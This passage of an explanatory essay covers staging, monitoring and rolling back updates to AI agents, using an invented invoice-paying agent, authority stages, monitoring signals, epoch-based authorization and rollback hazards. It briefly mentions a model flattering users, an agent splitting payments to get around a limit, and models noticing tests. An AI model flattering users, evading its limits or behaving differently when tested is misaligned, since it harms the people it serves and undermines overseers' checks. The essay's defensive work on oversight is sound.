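A larger trial would not have solved this. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week, so even 1% of them would have been a sample of 5 million. But the trial measured approval, which flattery tends to raise. OpenAI thinks one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the training and the trial may have shared the same bias. The invoice agent could likewise pass a flawed trial if the vendor measured suppliers' complaints, since a supplier who is paid twice may not complain.

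The speed of the rollout also mattered. OpenAI monitored the new version mostly after everyone had it. Keeping it to a small share of users for longer might have given the company time to gather evidence about the testers' doubts. The model's first users did provide useful evidence, but the company asked them the wrong question.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the trial results look good, to add tests for flattery, and to consider letting volunteers test updates early. It also promised to announce even small updates. It had not announced this one because it expected the effect to be subtle.

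### Staging model updates in 2026

The comparisons that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for new models come from tests run before or around release. A business customer may still be unable to tell when its requests have moved to a new version. Chishti and colleagues point out that companies hosting models rarely publish detailed version identifiers or change notices.

A gradual change on the provider's side can also confuse customers. Chishti and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on three faults in 2025, one of which misdirected up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. At that rate, a customer who sent five test requests would have a 42% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

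Customers can therefore run a second staged rollout of their own, as long as the provider lets them keep the old model for a while. Microsoft's hosting service lets them keep it until Microsoft retires the model. Chishti and colleagues suggest that customers write down what the model must do, group their tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and reject any update that falls short in any group. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of tests on database code, always use the correct output format, and never produce a security violation.

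They chose such thresholds by intuition, and they leave open how many times to repeat each test. The arithmetic above partly answers this. They ran each prompt three to five times, but a format error that occurs in one run in ten has a 59% chance of not appearing in five runs. A 95% chance of seeing it requires about 30 runs. Showing that the format is always correct would take more runs than is practical, so a program should also check the format each time the agent is about to act.

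*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) gives similar advice for industrial plants, where an AI agent might propose how to recover from a broken valve. It recommends using a fixed model version, recording that version with every decision, and replaying past faults whenever the model changes. The new model passes if an independent checker accepts its proposed actions, even if it words them differently. The invoice firm could use the recorded versions to find which payments to re-examine if a model later turned out to be faulty.

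### What a small first group can't show

Rare faults are the easiest to miss. If version 2 pays the wrong account once in 10,000 payments, it will probably make no wrong payments for the first group of 20 customers in the first three days, but about ten a day once it is released to all 2,000. Waiting a month would help, as would limiting what version 2 may do during the trial.

A fault with a delayed trigger can go unnoticed even in a large group. Version 2 might fail only on the last day of the month, when suppliers send statements as well as bills. If the rollout takes two weeks in the middle of the month, every customer will have version 2 before anyone sees the fault. When likely trigger dates are predictable, the vendor can schedule one stage to cover a month end, or set a test machine's clock forward. Neither measure is reliable against malicious code, because an attacker can make it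 wait for a signal from a server instead of a date.

Attackers can also target particular customers. Suppose a malicious update changes the bank account only on bills from one company's suppliers. If that company is one of the vendor's 2,000 customers, a randomly chosen first group of 20 has a 1% chance of including it, and the other customers' payments will show nothing wrong. Reading the changed code or checking where it came from is more likely to reveal such an attack than checking other firms' payments, however many are correct.

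Some faults occur only once nearly everyone has the update. Google notes that performance problems usually appear only under heavy load, which a small group doesn't create and a release at a quiet hour may miss. One example is the payment connector that repeats any request left unanswered for five seconds. With 20 customers, the bank answers in one second, so the connectors don't repeat any requests. With 2,000 customers starting at the same hour, the bank slows down and the connectors repeat their requests, which slows the bank further and causes some suppliers to be paid twice. The vendor could find this earlier by simulating the load against a test service, but Google warns that artificial traffic in a billing system can end up charging real customers.

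The two groups can also affect each other. If both versions share a list of suppliers and version 2 writes wrong account numbers into it, version 1 will start paying the wrong accounts too. Their error rates then rise together, so the comparison shows no difference. As well as comparing versions, the vendor needs fixed limits, such as no payments to accounts the bank hasn't verified.

### When the update is a security fix

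A slow rollout also delays security fixes. Attackers can find the flaw by comparing the corrected program with the old one, so customers still waiting for the update may be in more danger after the release than before it.

As an invented example, suppose one update in a hundred has a fault that would cost the firm €20,000, and waiting for the first group's results catches half of these faults. Waiting then saves an average of €100 per update. If the unpatched hole carries a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of a €50,000 theft, each day of waiting costs €50, and the firm should wait no longer than two days. If criminals are already using the hole and the daily chance is one in fifty, each day costs €1,000, and the firm should wait a couple of hours at most.

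Two hours is still enough to catch the worst accidents. CrowdStrike's file crashed machines quickly, so releasing it to a small group for an hour first would have spared nearly all of the 8.5 million devices and delayed the new detection rules by only an hour. A hurried defensive change also caused Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025. According to Plushcap's *Code Orange*, which summarises the company's own account, the configuration change was meant to protect customers from a flaw in React, a widely used library for building web pages.

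Microsoft's security software uses separate tracks for slow and fast updates. As Weber explains, its monthly updates can change kernel code and go through weeks of testing. Its detection updates, which may come several times a day, are too urgent for that. They still go to internal devices and early-access customers first, but they change only components outside the kernel, where an error is much less likely to crash the whole computer. Customers can choose to install detection updates less often on critical servers, but those servers then get protection against new attacks later.

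The invoice agent's vendor could do the same. If a fix only makes the agent reject more bills, the vendor could release it briefly to the first group and then to all customers within hours, because the worst likely effect is a late payment. A fix that changes how the agent chooses an account should go through the longer stages, even if the vendor labels it urgent. If criminals are already exploiting the flaw, customers can hold all payments for a day while the first group tries the fix.

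## Watching the new version and taking it back

A staged rollout limits how many customers a faulty version can reach, but each customer who receives version 2 still gives it all of version 1's authority. A customer can also grant that authority in stages, even if the vendor releases the update to everyone at once. Version 2 then starts with no power to act, and the customer gives it more of version 1's authority as its results come in.

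### From copies of bills to the full limit

For the invoice agent, there could be five stages:

| Stage | What version 2 may do | What the firm can learn | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| In parallel | Work on copies of bills and record what it would have paid | Where it disagrees with version 1 | Very little, if it can reach nothing but its AI model |
| Reading | Open the Invoices folder and the purchase orders itself | Which messages it opens and which servers it contacts | It passes on something confidential |
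| Drafting | Prepare payments, which the bookkeeper releases | How often the bookkeeper has to correct it | The bookkeeper releases a bad payment without looking |
| Low limit | Pay up to €50 by itself and draft the rest | Whether the money arrives once and in the right account | Small payments go astray |
| Full grant | Pay up to €500 by itself | How often rare faults occur | Anything the grant allows |

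Version 1 keeps paying all the bills during the first two stages. After that, the firm has to decide which version handles each bill, because otherwise both may pay the same one. The bank should enforce the €50 limit by giving version 2 its own payment key.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI agents that diagnose and repair IT services, recommends a similar order. An agent first replays past incidents, then investigates live ones without being able to change anything, then acts under supervision, and gets limited freedom only after repeated good results. Researchers have hardly studied the supervised stage. Of the 22 systems the survey audited, 20 only advise or investigate, none acts under supervision, and two act by themselves within set bounds. Evidence about agents with more freedom is scarce partly because collecting it is risky, since an agent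 has to act on a live service before anyone can see what its actions do.

Somebody also has to decide when version 2 moves up. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) recommends looking at how often people agree with the agent or override it, and how often it declines to answer, but sets no pass marks because these depend on the field. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives a more specific rule, based on the share of outputs in each batch that a person had to correct. The agent moves up if this share is below a fixed limit and lower than three batches earlier, and a person authorises the move. It moves down automatically when the share gets too high.

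Read literally, this rule would never promote an agent that needed no corrections, because its share of corrections can't fall below zero. A new version may be good from the start, so the firm should drop the requirement to improve. Weber and Taneja point out that few corrections may mean only that the reviewer has stopped checking, which is a more serious problem. They recommend planting known errors from time to time. The firm could slip a forged bill with a harmless test account on it among the drafts and see whether the bookkeeper releases the payment.

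Success at one stage is only partial evidence that the next will go well. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of paper trading, in which an agent places simulated orders. This can show that the agent keeps to its limits, but not how it handles partly filled orders or a broker outage. Similarly, bills under €50 are mostly for items such as stationery and phone lines, so paying them correctly is weak evidence that the software can handle a three-page repair bill for €480. The bookkeeper therefore still releases the larger payments during the fourth stage.

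The five stages could last for weeks because it takes many payments to see a rare fault. To save time, the firm could give the full grant straight away to an update that only corrects a spelling mistake, and keep the stages for new models, new tools and changes to the payment code.

### What a fault costs before somebody stops it

A rough estimate shows what the low limit is worth:

loss before stopping = actions per hour × share harmful × loss per action × hours to detection

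Suppose a company's agent makes 200 payments an hour, 1% of them are wrong, each wrong payment loses €400, and nobody notices for six hours. The company loses 200 × 0.01 × €400 × 6 = €4,800. With a limit of €50 per payment, it loses at most 200 × 0.01 × €50 × 6 = €600. Without that limit, it would also lose €600 if someone noticed the fault after 45 minutes.

The second figure assumes that the agent doesn't respond to the limit by making more payments. If the agent splits a €400 bill into eight payments of €50, the company loses just as much as before, so it also needs a limit on the daily total.

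When estimating the loss per action, Abbas and colleagues count only the net damage from a payment that just moves money between parties. If an honest supplier returns a double payment, the damage is perhaps €20 of staff time, whereas a payment to a fraudster loses the full amount. They would also include the harm the error does to other people, such as a supplier who has to wait for money.

Limits and fast detection can substitute for each other only when the harm is reversible or bounded. Suppose version 2 sends a stranger the manager's letters to a lawyer. A payment limit wouldn't prevent this, and an alarm one minute later would be too late, because a single message does all the harm. The only protection is to deny the agent access to the letters. Detection also helps little when losses grow faster than people can react, as they did at Knight Capital.

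It therefore makes sense to sort an agent's tools by whether anyone can undo what they do. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for financial institutions that use AI agents, gives each tool a weight: 0.5 for reading internal data, 1 for reading from an outside service, 2.5 for making a reversible change, and 5 for making an irreversible one, such as a wire transfer. The weights for reading look too low for an agent that can also send messages, because it could disclose what it reads and nobody can undo a disclosure.

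### Which signals to watch

How quickly the firm detects a problem depends on what it monitors. One of the easiest signals to monitor is the agent's first use of a permission. An alert on the first message opened outside the Invoices folder would go off within minutes if version 2 began searching the whole mailbox. The alert requires only a list of what version 1 has done, and it catches the changes that a comparison of permissions misses.

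The firm can keep a list of the bank accounts, mail addresses and servers to which version 1 has sent money or data, and check every addition. When postmark-mcp began sending blind copies, the new address would have appeared in the mail log with the first message. Some additions are innocent, such as a new supplier's bank account, so the alert should show whether the account is in the purchasing records.

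If the gateway starts to refuse more requests, version 2 is attempting things that its grant doesn't cover. The agent's own refusals, when it holds a bill and asks the manager, are also worth counting. A fall in these can be as bad as a rise, because a version that reads €1,200 as €1.20 asks less often. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* also recommends tracking how often people override the agent, and returning it to read-only work if it takes more actions that its evidence doesn't support. After a model change, unreadable answers are another early sign of trouble. Vyas and colleagues consider a broken output format more likely than worse reasoning and easier for a program to detect.

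The agent's spending includes its running costs as well as the payments it makes. If version 2 uses three times as much computing per bill as version 1, it may be repeating work or handling material it shouldn't have.

Complaints are the slowest signal. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made the company's coding agent worse for some users in spring 2026:

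- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. It reversed this after 34 days.
- On 26 March, it released a bug that made the agent keep losing its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed this after 15 days.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt the quality of the code. It removed this after four days.

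Anthropic made the first change deliberately and announced it, so not all of the 34 days count as slow detection. But the company found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation at first, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a general decline. The bug probably also used up people's allowances faster, which they reported as a separate problem. A chart of usage per session, split by version, might have revealed the bug sooner.

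### When the update spoils the baseline

Most of these signals depend on comparing the software's behaviour with what was normal for version 1. If version 2 checks the mailbox every ten minutes instead of once a night, the monitor may raise an alarm over a harmless change. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* warns that even a new log format can look like new behaviour.

Missing a real fault is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. If version 2 renames the log entry for a refused request, the monitor counts no refusals and reports no problem. And if the monitor keeps updating its baseline from recent activity, after a few weeks it will treat version 2's faults as normal.

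The firm can reduce both problems by storing the version number with every log entry and keeping version 1's baseline unchanged until somebody approves version 2. Fixed rules, such as no payments to unregistered accounts, and same-day comparisons with version 1 don't depend on the old baseline.

Narayanan and Nagaraj's monitor shows how completely a new model can spoil a baseline. It looks at the reasoning that an agent writes down before it acts, and converts each piece of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average over a set of approved runs is the baseline, g. The average over the latest 100 runs is p, and the monitor computes

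D = 1 − (g · p) / (|g| |p|)

D is zero when the two averages point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. If D passes a threshold, a person reads a sample of the reasoning. If it passes one and a half times the threshold, the system takes the agent out of service. A new model may word its reasoning differently even when it makes the same decisions, so the old g no longer applies.

The threshold is easy to get wrong even without an update. In a simulation, Narayanan and Nagaraj set it by splitting 500 approved runs into halves and measuring how far apart the halves were. The monitor then flagged healthy agents about 90% of the time, because an average over 100 live runs varies more than an average over 250. Setting the threshold with the real sample sizes solved this. They acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision, so an unchanged D doesn't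 prove that an agent is sound.

### Suspending the agent whenever its model changes

Narayanan and Nagaraj conclude that whenever the model changes, the institution must suspend the agent, discard its baseline, and test it again. The institution then builds a new baseline from the results and lets the agent resume only if it passes. They allow no exceptions for agents in the upper two of their three risk tiers. A change to an agent's basic instructions also triggers the tests.

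They don't measure what this would cost, but their rules allow an estimate. An agent's risk score is

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

where I is the possible harm from 1 to 10, A is the agent's autonomy from 1 to 5, and T is the total weight of its tools, up to 20. If the invoice agent has I = 7, A = 4 and T = 6, its score is 19.2, which puts it in the middle tier. It then needs at least 200 sample runs, and people must review at least 10% of them. At ten minutes each, twenty reviews take over three hours. With seven model changes a year, that makes about 23 hours. If each round of tests lasts two days, about 100 bills arrive in the meantime and have to wait.

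The burden would be heavier for large institutions, because one new model can affect many agents at once. The simulation has 17 agents, with four in the top tier (500 runs each), six in the middle (200) and seven at the bottom (50). If all of them used the same model, replacing it would stop all 17 and require 3,550 runs. People would have to review 355 of those runs, which means about 59 hours of reading before all the agents could work again.

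This seems acceptable for a payment agent but excessive for one that only formats reports. If the provider keeps the old model available, the agent can use it while the new one is being tested, which avoids most of the disruption. Suspension makes most sense when the provider replaces the model on its own schedule, but the institution still has to notice the change. Narayanan and Nagaraj's system regularly checks the model's version with the provider, so it would miss a change made without a new version. Their evidence comes from simulated data and involved no real language model, so it doesn't show how many faulty models the tests would catch.

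*Soei* (2026) proposes a milder rule for coding agents. An agent keeps its level of autonomy after a model upgrade, but automatically loses it if its results in repeated tests or real use become worse than a set threshold. This avoids the downtime, but a faulty version can act with full authority until its results cross that threshold.

### Authority that follows the evidence

Suspension removes all of an agent's authority, including the part that the update gave no reason to doubt. Shajari's Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), published in November 2026, reduces the authority to what the remaining evidence supports. It works as follows:

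1. The person or organisation in charge sets a ceiling, much like Zhang and Zhang's effect ceiling.
2. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, X_t) both hold, where X_t is the present state of the agent and its surroundings. The manager's trial is still a valid record after a model change, but it no longer applies, because it tested a different model.
3. The evidence that counts supports claims, such as "this agent reads amounts correctly".
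4. A policy turns the supported claims into the agent's current authority, which can't exceed the ceiling.
5. If that authority changes in either direction, the system raises a counter, called the epoch, by one.
6. Every approval carries the epoch in which the system gave it. The final checkpoint before an action takes effect rejects any approval from an earlier epoch.

The last step deals with actions that have been approved but not yet carried out. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42. A program that treats the queued order as approved would still send it to the market. The checkpoint rejects the order because its approval dates from epoch 41, and the order then needs a complete new approval under epoch 42. A system that checked only for policy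 edits would have let the order through, because nobody had edited a policy.

Suppose twelve of the invoice agent's payments are waiting when an update replaces the model. The trial no longer applies, the limit drops from €500 to €50, and the epoch changes. The gateway then sends all twelve back for a new decision. This protects the firm but causes a short delay, even for payments that had nothing wrong with them.

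Shajari tested the system in one simulated domain, with a trading agent and a simulated broker. When the market moved outside the conditions in which the agent had proved itself, its largest permitted order fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and it could only propose trades. Its authority returned when the market moved back within those conditions. A more risk-tolerant policy, given the same evidence, still let it trade up to $5,000. Replacing the model also reduced its authority, but changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect. An order approved under epoch 1 never reached the broker once epoch 2 had begun. Shajari argues that a new version needs to gain authority gradually, but the tests didn't include this.

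These results show that the mechanism works as designed, but whether it would protect a real firm depends mostly on information from outside the system. The epoch advances only if the system is informed of a change, so a payment connector keeps its old approval if its maker rewrites it without telling anyone. Somebody must also have recorded that the evidence depends on the connector. Recent models often infer that they may be in a test, so good test results may not carry over to real use.

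If the firm's gateway checks the epoch just before it calls the bank, the epoch can still change during the call. To close that gap completely, the bank would have to check the epoch as part of accepting the payment. Once the bank has accepted the payment, changing the epoch cannot recall the money.

### Going back to version 1

When the signals look bad, reducing version 2's authority is often faster and safer than the usual response, a rollback. The firm can return version 2 to drafting by blocking its payment key, and the bookkeeper can release urgent payments by hand. Nothing has to be reinstalled, and the firm has time to find out whether version 1 would be better.

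A rollback may not be safe, because it also brings back old flaws. If version 2 fixed a double-payment bug or closed a security hole, restoring version 1 undoes the fix. Knight Capital's staff made their losses worse in this way when they restored the old code.

Version 1 may also be unable to read what version 2 has written. Suppose version 2 marks paid bills in a new field of the firm's records. Version 1 doesn't read that field, so it treats thirty-one paid bills as unpaid and pays them again. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* calls changes in how programs store or exchange data the most common reason that a rollback fails. Even a small change can cause problems. If two servers are set to exchange a signal every five seconds and an update makes one of them send it every ten, the other treats it as failed and closes the connection.

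AWS avoids this by splitting such a change into two releases. The first can read both the old and the new format but still writes the old one. After a few days, once AWS has checked that every server is running the first release without trouble, a second release begins to write the new format. If the second release fails, AWS can go back to the first, which can read everything written so far. AWS can't safely go back any further, which is why it waits between the two releases.

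AWS also tests whether it can go back to the old version. It installs the new version on half of its test servers, then on all of them, and then restores the old version in the same way, with realistic traffic throughout. The invoice firm could run a similar test on a copy of its records, with payments switched off. It would let version 2 process a day's bills, restore version 1, and check whether version 1 tries to pay any of them again.

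Rolling back version 2 doesn't undo what it has already done outside the firm. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* describes STRATUS, a group of AI agents that repairs cloud services and reverses its own failed repairs. Its guarantee that a repair won't leave the service worse off holds only if nothing else changes the system at the same time and every action can be faithfully undone. Restarting a server may meet these conditions, but making a payment doesn't. The firm can ask an honest supplier to return the money, but a fraudster will have moved it on.

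A rollback is also an update, so version 1 shouldn't get its full authority back automatically. The payment connector may have changed while version 1 was out of use, its AI model may have been retired, and an old backup may contain a revoked key. Replaying the past week's bills would reveal most of these problems within an hour or two. Meanwhile, somebody should check every payment the bank's log shows under version 2's key, starting with payments to accounts version 1 had never paid.
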